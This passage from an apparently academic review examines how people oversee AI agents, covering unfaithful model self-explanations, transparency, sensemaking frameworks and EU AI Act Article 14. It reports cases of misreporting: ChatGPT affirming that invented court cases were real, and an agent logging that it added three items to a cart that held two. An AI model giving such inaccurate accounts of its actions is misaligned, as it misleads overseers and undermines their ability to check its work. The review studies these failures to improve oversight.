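A language model can also answer "Why did you do that?" in fluent prose. Its explanation may be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the output arose. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanations of itself are never faithful. To explain an earlier answer, the model runs again, predicting likely words as it did the first time. It has no record of the training data, parameters or internal activity that produced the answer, so it can't report them. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", a statement that looks like an explanation but comes from outside the process it describes.

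His best-known example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were.

Sarkar's claim that a faithful account is "theoretically impossible" is too strong. In the usual design of these models, each new word draws on internal results computed for earlier words, so a model may have access to some trace of how it reached its answer. That access doesn't guarantee an accurate report, and Sarkar cites several studies in which models misdescribed the basis of their own output. He also mentions one in which models' accounts of which inputs had mattered were about as good as those from a standard analytical method. Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers can influence the answer, but it may still leave out something that mattered. It is safest for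 operators to treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis to check.

Operators often don't need to know the true cause of a model's output. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula wants to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and can test both without knowing how the model produced it. Sarkar therefore recommends aids that don't require trusting what the model says, such as sources a person can open. Sarkar also suggests that models give arguments for and against an answer instead of claiming to explain it, which is close to Miller's evaluative AI.

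For an agent, a false account of its actions may matter more than a false account of its reasons. One participant in the Magentic-UI study used the agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added all three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A designer can prevent this kind of error by recording actions from the browser instead of from the agent's description. A display that repeats the agent's description has the same flaw as the autopilot's alarm on the Royal Majesty, which compared two position estimates that relied on the same compass.

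Asking the agent to check its own work carries a similar risk. Some of Dissanayake's participants did this, or had the agent write the tests. Such tests can be useful if the person understands what they cover, but an agent that gets a requirement wrong may well write a test with the same mistake.

### What builders mean by transparency

When several agents work together, an operator may also need to know which agent did what. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built such systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other roles, such as product management or design.

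They disagreed about what transparency means. Some wanted to tell users what a system can't do, because advertising usually covers only what it can do. Others wanted to show developers the inner workings so they could find bugs, but thought it was too early to show much to ordinary users. One argued for logs that let both groups follow the agents' messages step by step. Several other meanings came up, including being able to reproduce a result and being able to audit the system.

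In the terms used here, a statement of limits supports the operator's mental model, while a log of messages supports a situation model of what is happening now. A company could provide either and call its system transparent. The interviews show what a small group of builders value, but not whether any of these things helps an operator understand a group of agents. The builders also knew how their systems worked, an advantage most operators lack.

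### Proposals that still need tests

Much other recent work proposes frameworks instead of reporting results. Lou and colleagues extend team situation awareness to AI agents. They argue that agents may break the theory's assumption that teammates who keep comparing notes will come to agree and stay in agreement. A person and an agent can share an accurate picture at noon, but the agent may have revised its plan several times by three o'clock. Each correction may make things worse if the agent draws the wrong lesson from it. They propose studying whether the person's and the agent's forecasts match. Researchers could do this now by pausing an agent, asking both the agent and the person what it will do next, and comparing their answers with what it does.

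*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes a person and an AI system as sharing one control loop, like a technician and a controller regulating the same oven. Each takes in information, compares it with a standard and acts to correct any difference.

- *Input adequacy* is about whether they have the right information between them. In emergency care, software may predict from health records what a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more help.
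- *Reference consonance* is about whether their aims and methods are compatible. They need not be identical.
- *Output operativity* concerns the actions that come out of the loop.

The model borrows from both sides of the dispute between Endsley and Klein. It places a situation model on the input side and uses the person's frame as the standard for comparison. Klein's theory doesn't separate the two so neatly, because the frame also determines what counts as input. Schrills and Franke call their model a conceptual framework and leave open whether the three qualities are separate, how to measure them, and whether they predict anything that existing concepts don't.

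Sensemaking researchers worry most about AI that interprets information for its users. In *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, Guan and Rieh (2026) note that researchers who read papers and sort them into themes build an understanding they can defend, while someone who receives a finished summary only judges whether it sounds plausible. The Magentic-UI participants who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable fit the second description.

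Guan and Rieh propose a shared workspace with three kinds of agent. In their invented example, a financial analyst suspects that share prices in a sector fall when lenders start charging riskier borrowers more. Her partner agent points out that she hasn't considered the times when borrowing costs rose and shares did not fall. A second agent adds her idea to the team's shared picture and keeps a colleague's rival idea beside it, and a third records who contributed what. The officers of the Royal Majesty also needed to keep rival explanations in view. But the agent that looks for gaps is itself a language model, and the proposal includes no test of whether it finds the gaps that matter.

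Two other works widen the subject from one operator to many. In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) reviews 101 articles on human-centred AI and argues that this research neglects time pressure, moral conflict and shifting groups of people, all of which are normal in a disaster. *Clarity in Complexity* draws on earlier research to describe explanations as built jointly by a user and a system. Neither work tests a design on people who supervise agents.

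### What Article 14 requires overseers to understand

European law will soon require some of this understanding. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing, but generally not a coding agent doing ordinary software work. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

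The article requires providers to supply a system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
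- intervene or stop it safely.

The wording comes closest to situation awareness, because it describes what a person should know. Understanding capacities and limitations calls for a mental model, monitoring for anomalies is close to Endsley's first level, and interpreting output is close to her second. Her third level is missing, because the list does not require the overseer to foresee what the system will do next. This is a serious gap for an agent that works for hours. Transparency comes in through the legal duty, which falls on the provider and the design of the system. Article 13 separately requires the system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output.

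Article 14 sets no test of whether overseers understand the system. Dissanayake's results suggest a warning won't be enough. The participants knew the checks were incomplete, which is the kind of limitation the article covers, and they still failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects. They were volunteers on low-stakes tasks, and trained overseers may do better, but a regulator would need to measure that with real errors.

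The list has little to do with sensemaking and does not require overseers to consider what else could explain an output. The nearest thing is a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This resembles the adversarial design that Kaur and colleagues recommend, and it depends on the two people checking the match independently. The master of the Royal Majesty did not have an independent check, because the officer who confirmed that the ship had passed the BB buoy had relied on the same GPS.
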